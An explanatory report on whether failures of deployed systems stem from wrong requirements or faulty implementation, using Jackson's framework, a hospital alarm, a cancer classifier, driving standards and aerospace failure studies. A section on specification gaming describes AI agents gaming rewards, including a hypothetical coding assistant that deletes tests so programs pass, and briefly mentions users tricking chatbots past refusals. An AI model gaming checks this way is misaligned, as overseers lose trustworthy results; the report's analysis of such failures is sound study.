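# How many failures of deployed AI systems come from wrong requirements, and how many from faulty implementation?

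## What is the difference between a specification error and an implementation error?

Software engineers sort the mistakes behind a failed system into two broad kinds. In a specification error, the system does what people asked, but causes harm because the request was wrong, incomplete or contradictory. In an implementation error, the request was sound, but the system doesn't carry it out. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car specify that it should brake only for people on marked crossings. If the car follows that rule and runs someone over in the middle of the block, that is a specification error. If they specify that it should brake for everyone, but a bug delays the brakes, that is an implementation error.

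Tests and code review can find implementation errors, where the system departs from its instructions. To find specification errors, where the instructions themselves are wrong, someone has to know where the system will run and whom it will affect. Anyone deciding how to spend an AI safety budget would therefore want to know how common each kind is. The terms come from ordinary software, where programmers write the rules by hand, and they are easiest to learn there. They are sometimes harder to apply to programs that learn their behaviour from data.

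### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

The usual account of "what people asked" comes from the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Zave traces it from their first joint paper in 1992 to a fuller framework in 1997. She sums up its message by saying that, for requirements, the environment in which a system works "is the only thing".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from its environment. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Customers want something to be true in the environment, such as that the lift comes when they press the button. But the machine interacts with the environment at only a few points. It can switch the motor on and sense that the car has reached a floor, but it cannot detect that a passenger has got tired of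 waiting and taken the stairs.

A full description of the problem needs three kinds of statement. A requirement (R) is a condition in the world that people need the system to bring about or maintain. A domain assumption (D) is a belief about the system's surroundings that holds, or should hold, whatever the system does. A specification (S) describes what the system must do, and it may mention only things the system can sense or control. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, distinguishes R from D by grammar, since a requirement expresses a wish and an assumption states a fact.

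A hypothetical hospital alarm, with made-up figures, shows how they are related. A sensor on each patient's finger estimates their blood oxygen level, a program monitors the readings, and a speaker sits on the nurses' desk.

- R: Whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90 percent and stays there, a nurse knows about it within 30 seconds.
- D: The sensor reading follows the patient's true level with a lag of at most 5 seconds. A nurse is always at the desk and notices the alarm within 5 seconds.
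- S: Whenever a patient's reading has stayed below 90 percent for 10 seconds, the alarm sounds within 2 seconds.

Only D connects R, which is about patients and nurses, to S, which is about readings and a speaker. With D, the delays total 5 + 10 + 2 + 5 = 22 seconds, within the limit of 30. The notation D, S ⊢ R means that R follows from D and S together. (Jackson writes E, for environment, instead of D.) Jackson wants R to follow with no further knowledge of the environment, so if the argument also depends on the speaker having power, that fact belongs in D as well.

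People tend to forget D because it looks obvious. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrates this with a traffic light. The specification is that the light never shows green in both directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Meeting the specification ensures the requirement only if D includes the assumptions that drivers obey the light and that their cars work.

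### Three ways to break the alarm

For the patient to be safe, the program must satisfy S, S and D together must guarantee R, and D must be true. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

If someone sets the threshold in the specification at 80 percent instead of 90, a patient can stay at 85 percent for an hour without the alarm sounding. The sensor is accurate, the nurse is at the desk and the program fully meets its specification, but S no longer ensures R.

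Suppose the threshold is 90 again, but at night one nurse covers two wards, and the alarm sounds on time while nobody is at the desk. The program has no mistakes, and S would be sufficient if D were true.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a real case of the same kind. Aircraft need reverse thrust to brake on the runway, but it is dangerous in the air, so it must work only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Control software cannot sense that directly. A standard solution uses sensors that pulse when the wheels turn, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. The false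 assumption was a major factor among several.

The last of the three failures is the only implementation error. S requires a separate ten-second count for each patient, but the programmer sets up a single timer for the whole ward. A healthy reading from one bed resets the count for all the others, so the alarm will never sound for a patient at 85 percent while a neighbour's readings are healthy. S and D are both correct, and the mistake is in the code.

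A failure can also be a mixed case, in which both kinds of error are necessary. Suppose a coding error makes the program freeze, and the specification has no provision for telling nurses that the monitor has stopped. Correct code would have prevented the freeze, and a proper provision would have brought someone to check the monitor.

### Whether a false assumption is a specification error

A false domain assumption counts as a specification error in this report, which is a fairly conventional choice. Jackson lists faulty reasoning about the environment as an error in requirements engineering, separate from plain programming errors. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson classifies wrong assumptions about the controlled system under flawed requirements.

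Another, practical reason to count errors in D and S together is that designers can often replace an assumption with a longer specification. Godfrey and colleagues point out that the traffic light could work without law-abiding drivers if steel walls rose from the road on red. In the hospital, a pager would remove the need for a nurse at the desk but add the assumption that nurses carry their pagers. The people who write D and S decide where one ends and the other begins, so separate counts would partly reflect that decision.

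Some engineers would still count them separately. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to machine-learning systems and ask whether each failure came from incomplete assumptions, poorly stated requirements, or a specification inadequate to meet the requirements. They keep these diagnoses separate because the repairs differ. When an assumption turns out to be false, engineers may leave the system unchanged and restrict the conditions for its use. On this view, a hospital that installs the alarm on a ward with no desk nurse, against the maker's instructions, has misused a sound product.

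Assumptions can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook describes a password lock that works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. As with a wrong threshold, testing the lock against its specification would not reveal the problem. Calling this a specification error may seem harsh on whoever specified the lock for the office, but that objection is about blame rather than what tests can detect. The narrower definition, which excludes such cases, would give a lower specification share (specification errors as a fraction of all the failures counted) from the same records.

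### Faults and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish three terms that are almost interchangeable in everyday speech: failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

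In the alarm with the single timer, the timer is the fault. It stays dormant while only one patient is on the monitors. A second patient arrives, healthy readings from the new bed keep resetting the count, and the program now holds a wrong number in memory, which is the error. The failure comes when the first patient's oxygen drops and no alarm sounds. ("Specification error" and "implementation error" use the word loosely, to mean a mistake. In this stricter vocabulary both would be faults.)

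Avižienis and colleagues judge correct service by the system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do, rather than by the document that describes that function. The alarm that stays silent at 85 percent has therefore failed, even though it complies with its specification. They call the cause a specification fault, and they include "unwarranted assumptions" among the examples. If we measured failure against the written specification instead, a system that complied with it could never fail, so no count of failures would include specification errors.

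They admit that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable". An investigator can demonstrate the single timer by pointing to a line of code, but showing that 80 percent was the wrong threshold requires arguing about what patients need, and perhaps persuading a manufacturer who disagrees. If that argument cannot be settled from the public record, the case is undetermined.

### Validation and verification

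Validation means checking that the specification fits the need, and verification means checking that the built system meets the specification. Easterbrook divides this work into four checks, each of which tests a different aspect of the alarm.

| Check | Question about the alarm | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Program against S | After 10 seconds below 90 percent, does the alarm sound within 2 seconds, for every bed? | The single timer |
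| S and D against R | Do the threshold and the delays secure what R demands? | A threshold of 80 in S when R has 90 |
| R against the real need | Are 90 percent and 30 seconds the right figures for these patients? | A wrong figure from the clinicians |
| D against the real world | Is a nurse always at the desk? | The empty desk at night |

The wrong threshold appears in two rows because the 80 could have come from two places. If somebody mistyped it while copying from R, someone can find the error by carefully comparing the documents. If the clinicians supplied 80, then R as written is wrong too and the documents match, so finding the error requires re-examining the medical need.

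Easterbrook classes checking S and D against R as verification, because in principle it is a matter of logic once all three are written down. Under the definitions used here, it is validation, because a specification that cannot ensure its requirement is met is the wrong specification. The choice of definitions affects any estimate of how much effort goes into verification and validation, and sources do not always make clear which definitions they use.

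Of the four checks, only the one comparing the program with S can routinely be automated. Testers can feed in simulated readings and time the alarm, but a test with one bed would miss the single-timer fault, so they need two beds, one with a healthy patient and one with an unhealthy patient. The check can also be done by formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Neither method would detect a threshold of 80 or an empty desk. Leveson writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that testing shows whether software is consistent with its requirements but cannot show whether those requirements are flawed. Formal verification has the same limit, because it compares one formal model with another.

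Somebody has to visit the ward at three in the morning to check the desk, because a daytime trial might go perfectly. It is also unclear who should make that visit. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, quote the software engineer Martyn Thomas, who wants developers to supply evidence that a system has the properties they claim for it. Thomas considers it a separate issue, for the owner, operator or regulator, whether those properties are enough in the real world. A maker could therefore verify the alarm thoroughly and hand it over to a hospital that never asks about the night shift.

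### Leveson's three ways, and a test for hard cases

Leveson's slides list three ways in which software can be reliable and "correct" but still unsafe. She uses "requirements" to mean roughly what this report calls the specification.

The software may correctly implement a requirement that is itself unsafe, as with the threshold of 80. Or the requirements may omit behaviour needed for safety. The alarm's specification, for example, doesn't cover a sensor slipping off a patient's finger, so the program does nothing when the readings stop. Or the software may do something unsafe beyond what the requirements specify. For example, the program might sound the alarm on time but also copy readings to the hospital network so often that it delays commands to the drug pumps.

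This list covers only software that meets its specification, so it leaves out ordinary coding errors. Jackson includes them in his own list, in a message that Ladkin and Sieker quote. His first category is the "pure software error", where the programmer's intention was right but the code does not achieve it. He then lists the faulty intention, where the program opens valve V when it should open valve W, and pairs of functions whose combination nobody has understood. An example of the last would be a night mode that quietens the ward's speakers so that patients can sleep, but also quietens the alarm.

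The unsafe extra behaviour is harder to place. Aviation engineers give it a category of its own. Zamira Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain a scheme of three properties that grew out of workshops sponsored by the US aviation regulator. Intent means that the written record of what a system should do matches what people want from it. Correctness means that the system matches the record. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the record does no unacceptable harm. The scheme's designers avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because readers bring their own meanings to them. In a count with only two main categories, though, the overloaded network has to go in one of them.

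Investigators can classify even a plain coding error as a specification error. Jackson gives the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, as an example of relatively straightforward programming errors, citing a study that Leveson co-wrote. Yet in her column Leveson reports that when others blame an accident on the software's logic, she always finds that the flaw stems from a lack of adequate requirements. The two could classify the same line of code differently. If an investigator can keep asking why the programmer made a mistake, almost any mistake can be traced to something the specification could have spelled out.

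Jackson's definition of a specification suggests where to stop. A specification must give the programmer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge", so a mistake is an implementation error if the programmer could have avoided it using the specification alone, and a specification error otherwise. The alarm's specification refers to "a patient's reading", and a programmer needs to know nothing about hospitals to see that each patient must have a separate count. The single timer is therefore an implementation error. If the text had been "whenever the reading has stayed below 90 percent", the programmer would have had to know that wards have more than one bed, and the same line of code would have resulted from a specification error. The network failure is also a specification error unless somebody had written down a limit on traffic, because the programmer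 could not otherwise have known about the pumps.

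## Can the distinction be drawn for a system that learns from data?

Jackson's stopping point depends on a specification detailed enough for a programmer to work from. Machine-learning models, which get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, rarely have one.

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts two functions. One takes a date and returns the next day in the Gregorian calendar. Its specification fixes the right answer for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug. The other takes a medical image and predicts whether the patient has cancer. Nobody can write down a rule for getting the right answer from an image, which is why the developers turned to machine learning. They have only a general description of the task and some examples, and they expect some answers to be wrong. Everyday concepts can be just as hard to specify. *Toward requirements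 specification for machine-learned components* gives the example of a pedestrian. Any driver can recognise one, but a written definition has to account for people in wheelchairs and people pushing bicycles.

Someone who says a learned system "did what it was asked" could mean that it met a written requirement, did well on its training objective (the number that training is designed to improve), or did what its developers intended.

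### One cancer classifier, judged three ways

Kästner's cancer model shows how much depends on the choice. The details here are made up, except the rate of about one cancer per 2,000 people screened.

A hospital's intent is to find cancers early enough to treat them. The developers cannot train a model on actual cancers directly, because the archive shows only which patients a doctor diagnosed, not which patients had cancer. They instead have the model predict whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within a year of the scan, and this is the target variable. Their written requirement is that, on scans from this hospital, the model must flag at least 90 percent of the patients with such a diagnosis and at most 2 percent of the others.

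A script uses the hospital's records to label each archived scan "yes" or "no". Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss function, a formula that turns its mistakes into a single number. Suppose the formula counts mistakes, and 50 of 100,000 scans have the label "yes". A model that flags nobody makes 50 mistakes. A second model that finds 45 of the 50 but also flags 1,000 healthy patients makes 5 + 1,000 = 1,005 mistakes, so its loss is higher, although it meets the requirement and the first model is useless. If the formula instead counts a missed cancer *w* times as much as a false alarm, the two losses are 50*w* and 5*w* + 1,000, and the second model has the lower loss once *w* exceeds about 22.

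The trained model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which the hospital calls the patient back. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Later, a second hospital with different scanners and older patients starts using the system.

Something can go wrong at each of these steps. The table shows what kind of error each mistake is under different interpretations of "what was asked".

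| Mistake | Written requirement | Training objective | Developers' intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cancers take longer than a year to diagnose | Specification | Specification | Implementation |
| The script swaps some of the labels | Implementation | Specification | Implementation |
| The loss function treats all mistakes alike | Implementation | Specification | Implementation |
| The threshold is too high to reach 90 percent | Implementation | No verdict | Implementation |
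| The second hospital's scans look different | Specification | Specification | Implementation |

If the specification is what the developers intended, every one of these failures is an implementation error, since nobody intended to miss cancers. Almost all of them become specification errors if the specification is instead the training objective, because training did reduce the loss on the labels it received. Kästner goes further and suggests that the learned model is itself the specification, derived from data much as a requirements engineer derives one from interviews. Almost the only implementation would then be the automatically generated code that runs the model. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and prefers to ask whether a model fits its purpose.

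Developers can set a required rate for a whole population of scans, even though no document settles the right answer for each scan, and a test on fresh scans can show that the model misses that rate. We can classify a failure without a complete specification, because we only need to know whether the system fell short of something people had required of it. The written requirement is also the only one of the three readings that puts some of the mistakes in each category.

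### Faults and insufficiencies in cars

The car industry has faced the same problem in its safety standards. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards from malfunctions, meaning failures or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent, such as a broken sensor or a software defect. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out the implicit assumption that a vehicle which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe, but a car can fail to detect a person in the rain without any malfunction.

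A companion standard, ISO 21448, calls such cases "functional insufficiencies" and divides them into two kinds (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. For example, a cruise control may follow too closely because its following distance was incompletely specified. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability that has the same effect, as when emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard.

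*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates the difference between insufficient specification and insufficient performance with the part of a car that detects obstacles. If the designers choose a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, the specification is insufficient. If the range is right but the detector misses too many obstacles, its performance is insufficient.

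A performance shortfall, as I will call it outside the standard's own vocabulary, is neither a coding bug nor a wrong requirement.

 

In a driving simulator, Bennaceur and colleagues connected a learned pedestrian detector, trained on a general collection of photographs, to a hand-written braking controller. The car consistently failed to brake for children, who look small to the camera. The requirement to detect pedestrians was sound, and there was no faulty line of code to correct. When the team trained the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in those scenarios fell from 100 percent to zero in normal weather.

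The line between functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates the two because engineers need different measures against each.

This in-between category is large. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, studied more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car stops driving itself, often because the human on board takes over. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, put the shares at 69 percent for functional insufficiencies and 14 percent for faults.

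These figures barely narrow down the specification share, because the 69 percent combines insufficiencies of specification and performance. Among disengagements caused by an insufficiency or a fault, the share could be anything from zero, if every insufficiency was one of performance, to 83 percent (69 ÷ 83), if every one was in the specification. Fu and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds, since finding root causes takes detailed knowledge of a system's internal parts. They sorted the insufficiencies by what the car got wrong, such as missing an object or breaking a traffic rule. They counted a fault only where a company clearly reported one, so the 14 percent may be too low.

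### The coding rule

The counts in later sections depend on whether the harm would still have occurred if the system had met every requirement set for it.

Here, "requirements set for it" means only what people had stated or plainly implied, before the event, about the system's own inputs and behaviour. It excludes the need behind those requirements, such as "no pedestrian gets hurt". Every collision with a pedestrian violates that need, so counting it as a requirement would leave no specification errors.

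Training objectives, labels and thresholds count as requirements only if no more general requirement is on record. The developers of the cancer model required 90 percent detection, so the loss function and the threshold were ways to reach that rate, and a bad choice of either is an implementation error. If the hospital had set no rate and had ordered the developers to flag every score above 0.9, the threshold would have been the requirement.

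The question has four possible outcomes:

- Specification error: the harm would still have occurred.
- Implementation error: the harm would not have occurred.
- Mixed case: the harm would not have occurred, but it also needed a gap or mistake in the specification.
- Undetermined case: the public record doesn't show what people required, or whether the system met it.

Koopman and Widen mention an easy case, a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This is a specification error. The system broke traffic law, and so arguably an implied requirement, but a stated requirement takes precedence over an implied one that contradicts it.

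ISO describes a case in which a car steers itself the wrong way while the driver is asleep, and a camera that should have noticed the sleeping driver does not. Both the steering and the camera fall short, so both faults are implementation errors. The case would be mixed if the designers had never called for any check on the driver, because the harm would then have required both the bad steering and the gap in the specification. Such a gap counts only if the designers knew of the hazard or a routine safety analysis would have revealed it, since someone can always imagine one more safeguard.

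Performance shortfalls can be classified in two ways. On the broad reading, they are implementation errors because the system missed a sound requirement. On the strict reading, they are a separate category, and only identifiable faults in code, hardware or data handling are implementation errors. Suppose that 100 failures consist of 40 specification errors, 15 coding faults, 35 performance shortfalls and 10 undetermined cases. Specification errors make up 40 percent of the total on both readings. Implementation errors outnumber them by 50 to 40 on the broad reading, but fall to 15 on the strict one.

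A secondary test is to check what the fix changed. If the developers introduced a new rule, chose a different target or narrowed the conditions of use, that points to a specification error. If they kept the requirements and changed the code, the data or the training, that points to an implementation error. This test is useful because public records sometimes describe the remedy in more detail than the cause of the failure.

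It is weaker evidence than the main question, though, so the main question takes precedence where the two tests disagree. The simulated car's failure had possible fixes in the data, the model, the controller and the requirements, and a company facing such a choice may simply pick the cheapest. Besides adding examples of children, Bennaceur and colleagues tried a larger detector, which was 17 percent more accurate but took 28 percent longer to run, so the car still braked too late at short distances. They also made the controller brake gently once the detector was 30 percent confident and fully above 85 percent, which cut collisions with children from 100 percent to 8 percent, and they rewrote the requirements to state limits on visibility.

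### Hard cases

Flawed training data can come from either an implementation error or a specification error. If a script accidentally swaps labels, the data no longer match what the developers asked for, so this is an implementation error. If the labels are what the developers intended but were a poor choice, it is usually a specification error.

The most important example of a bad choice is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. In the cancer model, diagnosis within a year stands in for having cancer. The model may predict diagnoses very well and still miss the kinds of patient whom doctors tend to diagnose late. Tests will not reveal this, because they use the same labels. This is a specification error, because the developers relied on the false domain assumption that diagnosis closely tracks disease. It would be an implementation error if the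 written requirement had called for cancers confirmed within five years and the team had used one year to save time.

Training can also leave open which rule a model learns, because many different rules may fit the same examples. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers trained models to recognise the disease from chest scans, using children's scans as the healthy comparison group. The models learned to tell adults from children, which worked on that data. Detecting Covid-19 was a sound requirement, but the models did not meet it, so this is a performance shortfall.

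When conditions change after training, how a failure is classified depends on the limits the designers had set. Bennaceur and colleagues treat moderate fog as a condition the car should handle, and extreme fog as a sign that the designers had not set the limits of use carefully enough. A crash in moderate fog would then be a performance shortfall, while a crash in extreme fog would be a specification error if the designers had assumed such weather would not occur. The cancer model's failure at the second hospital is also a specification error, since the written requirement covered only the first.

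Raji and colleagues give impossible tasks a separate category in their taxonomy of AI failures. For example, if early tumours of some type leave no trace on a scan, no model can find them there. The answer to the main question is misleading here, because a system that met the requirement would have prevented the harm. But the developers wrongly assumed that the scans contained the necessary information. Setting an impossible task is therefore a specification error, while failing at a task that is merely too hard for the chosen model is a performance shortfall.

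A requirement may also permit the mistake that causes harm. A cancer model that meets its 90 percent target can still miss one diagnosed patient in ten. Under the coding rule, such a miss is a specification error, even when no better model exists. The developers knew that there would be misses, and Kästner stresses that the rest of a system has to tolerate some wrong answers. The developers could have required a doctor to look at the scans as well.

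In driving, it can be difficult to establish that the system failed to meet a requirement. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector can overlook an obstacle for a moment without danger, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but overlooking it for longer may cause a crash. An investigator therefore needs the whole sequence of detections. Software that predicts what other drivers will do, or plans the car's path, has no ground truth to be compared with, so more of these cases will be undetermined.

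Misuse does not excuse the designers if they could reasonably have foreseen it. ISO counts falling asleep at the wheel, or switching on a motorway feature in a city, as foreseeable misuse, but excludes deliberate abuse. The coding rule does the same, except when a user tricks a chatbot into complying with requests its makers required it to refuse. The chatbot has then missed a requirement, so the failure counts as an implementation error on the broad reading.

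### Specification gaming and alignment

AI safety researchers have a similar pair of terms. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and the goal that the trained model pursues. In the standard examples, outer misalignment can be treated as a specification error and inner misalignment as an implementation error.

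In specification gaming, a system does well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. It learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The researchers had asked only for points, so this was both an outer misalignment and a specification error. In CoinRun, another video game, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, so this was an inner misalignment. If the requirement was to reach the coin wherever it was, the failure was also a performance shortfall.

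The match fails because alignment researchers judge behaviour against the training objective, while the coding rule uses the requirement. Suppose a company requires a coding assistant to repair faulty programs, and trains it with a reward each time a program passes its tests. If the assistant learns to delete the tests, the reward was wrong, so the failure is an outer misalignment. But the company had required working repairs and could have checked for them, so under the coding rule the failure is a performance shortfall. Counting every bad reward as a specification error would also be reasonable, and would raise the share of failures attributed to specification.

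Inner misalignment can also be a specification error. Suppose the designers of the CoinRun program had required success only on levels with the coin at the right, and had assumed there would be no other levels. A moved coin would then have violated a domain assumption. A crash in ordinary code is an implementation error, but it is neither an outer nor an inner misalignment.

Even alignment researchers find it hard to apply their own terms consistently. When the reward comes from human judges, it may be unclear what they would have rewarded in situations that never came up in training. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. In its example, a ban on kidnapping people seems too obvious to spell out for an AI with a narrow job, so avoiding kidnapping feels like the responsibility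 of the training process.

### Whether every failure is a missing requirement

Obvious but unwritten requirements bring back the objection that investigators can trace almost any failure to the specification. If a car misses a child in fog, they can claim that the designers should have required it to detect children in fog, and hindsight will make the omission look more glaring than it was. They could also classify every harmful failure as an implementation error, because every system has an unspoken requirement not to hurt anyone.

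Counting only requirements that people stated or plainly implied beforehand blocks both moves. A requirement is plainly implied if a competent reader of the stated requirements would have agreed, before the event and without knowing more about the environment, that they included it. "Detect pedestrians" plainly implies detecting children, so missing a child is a performance shortfall. It less clearly implies keeping track of a person who is already under the car, which a robotaxi failed to do in one accident that Koopman and Widen describe. "Hurt no one" doesn't count, because it describes a condition in the world rather than what the system should do.

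A drawback of this reply is that the verdict depends on what people wrote down. Suppose two companies sell the same detector, and one promises that it works in moderate fog while the other assumes clear weather. If each detector misses a pedestrian in the fog, the first company has a performance shortfall and the second has a specification error. A system with few or vague written requirements has little to violate, so more of its failures count as specification errors. Internal requirements are also rarely public, so whoever classifies the failure may have to infer them from manuals, advertising and investigators' findings. Two careful people will sometimes infer different requirements, and if there is too little evidence to tell who is right, the case is undetermined.

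## What did earlier studies of software failures find?

Long before machine learning became common, many engineers who classified failures in ordinary software concluded that most serious ones came from problems with the requirements. *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software* collects examples of this claim. Leveson wrote in 1986 that most accidents involving software come from errors in the requirements specification, and Ladkin later put the figure at over 90 percent. In studies that actually counted failures, the share attributed to requirements ranges from 8 percent to about half. Most of these studies use "requirements" for almost anything that goes wrong before design begins, which is close to what this report calls a specification error.

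### Thirty-four accidents with control systems

One of the best-known counts is in *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why industrial control systems fail from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its analysis of incidents has not changed since the first edition in 1995. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) still ranks the booklet among the most cited publications in its field.

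The HSE booklet covers 34 incidents, 12 of them in detail, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). Machines crushed or trapped people, gas and acid escaped, and a drilling rig began to list. HSE assigned each incident one primary cause and classified it by the stage of the system's life in which it arose. Inadequate specification accounted for 44 percent of incidents, changes made after the system entered service for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent.

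HSE attributed about 15 of the 34 incidents to specification, 7 to changes after commissioning, and 5 to design and implementation, with 5 and 2 in the remaining two categories. Specification was the largest group but not a majority. Its share rises to 75 percent if we count only the 20 incidents attributed to either specification or design and implementation. The seven changes after commissioning could be errors of either kind, since a technician who alters a safety guard might fit it badly or might not ask whether the new arrangement is safe. If all seven were specification errors, specification would account for 65 percent of the 34 incidents.

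HSE also said its purpose was to raise awareness, and it chose incidents in which people could have prevented obvious defects, so the 34 are not a random sample of control-system failures. Control systems also include sensors, valves and wiring as well as software. People who quote the figure tend to leave out these limits. For example, the tutorial slides *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* present the 44 percent under the heading "Most accidents are caused by poor requirements".

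Johnson and Holloway attribute different figures to the same booklet: 40 percent requirements, 26 percent hardware failures, 11 percent software bugs, 6 percent maintenance and 17 percent system use. A revision between editions cannot explain the difference, because HSE did not change the analysis. The 40 percent also cannot come from 34 incidents, since 13 out of 34 is 38 percent and 14 is 41 percent. All five percentages would fit a set of 35, so they may come from a different set of incidents. The 44 percent figure is safer to use.

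### Spacecraft errors before and after launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 errors that engineers found while testing the software of two space probes, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because their effects could have been serious or catastrophic. For each of these, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely.

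In about half of the safety-related errors (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo), a function existed but behaved incorrectly. Others were missing operations, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or faulty interactions with other components. Still others were wrong values in a condition or limit, like the 80 percent threshold in the hospital alarm. Errors of this last type were especially dangerous, since 73 percent of them were safety-related.

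Apart from the faulty interactions, the main human mistake behind these errors was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Errors unrelated to safety came more often from the design phase.

Lutz's results support the view that dangerous errors tend to begin with requirements, but they don't establish that the written requirements were wrong in most cases. If a developer misreads a clearly documented limit, the mistake would be an implementation error under the coding rule but a failure to understand requirements in Lutz's scheme.

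Testers also caught all of these errors before the software went into use. Tests tend to miss errors in requirements, so these errors might cause a larger share of the failures that escape testing.

Ten years later, Lutz and Mikulski, a colleague at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), compared 326 anomaly reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers with 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft that had already launched. (An anomaly is any behaviour that the staff did not expect.) For their paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, they each classified every report separately, then settled their differences in discussion. They found that a project had discovered a new requirement, or learned that somebody had misunderstood an existing one, in 65 of the test reports (20 percent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 percent).

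The share was lower after launch, but the two sets of reports are not closely comparable. The test reports came from a single project and included minor problems, whereas the flight reports came from seven missions and covered only critical problems. The gap disappears among reports that led to a change in the flight software. Missing or incomplete requirements accounted for 35 of 160 such reports in testing (22 percent) and 11 of 44 in flight (25 percent). *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports 46 of 218 (21 percent) for a larger set of test reports.

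Some of the 25 discoveries in flight were not specification errors. In seven, the software behaved as required but surprised the operators. On one spacecraft, for example, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. In four others, engineers wrote a new software requirement to compensate for hardware that had failed or degraded, such as a damaged solar array that would not deploy correctly. Classifying these four by what the fix changed would wrongly count hardware failures as requirements errors. Excluding both groups leaves 14 discoveries, or 7 percent of the critical reports. That count may be too strict, because a designer who uses "deploy" to mean "close" has arguably made a false assumption about the operators.

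### NASA's collection of failures in use

*Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) collects 47 incidents from 1962 to 2021, most involving spacecraft, rockets or aircraft. Each caused, or nearly caused, the loss of lives, missions, time or money. The software produced wrong output in 41 of the 47 incidents (87 percent), and stopped or produced nothing in the other six. A reboot would have cleared the problem in only four cases.

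Prokop also asked two questions that relate more closely to specification. One was whether adding code could have prevented the incident, and the answer was yes for 17 incidents, or 36 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 30 percent. The other was whether the project could reasonably have known about the problem beforehand. The answer was no in about 20 percent of cases, which Prokop calls "unknown unknowns". Prokop's update, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, extended the set to 55 incidents. The share that added code could have prevented rose to 40 percent, and unknown unknowns fell to 16 percent. Prokop classed ten of the 55, or 18 percent, as programming mistakes in the traditional sense, such as typing errors and badly timed parallel processes.

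The 40 percent and the 18 percent may not correspond to specification errors and implementation errors. Prokop considers equating missing code with missing requirements, but objects that in practice nobody writes requirements detailed enough to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication as they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether a requirement should have mentioned the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. Under the coding rule, a general requirement to navigate anywhere in the world would plainly include crossing the line, so the missing code could well be an implementation error.

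The Mars Polar Lander is a clearer example. In 1999 its landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early. Prokop records the failure as missing code. But the developers had intended the program to ignore touchdown signals until a later stage of the descent, and they implemented that logic incorrectly.

Another 24 of the 55 incidents involved neither missing code nor what Prokop counts as a programming mistake. Some began with an operator's bad command, and others with wrong configuration data. In 1965, for instance, a programmer entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees per 24 hours instead of 360.98, and the Gemini 5 capsule landed 130 kilometres short.

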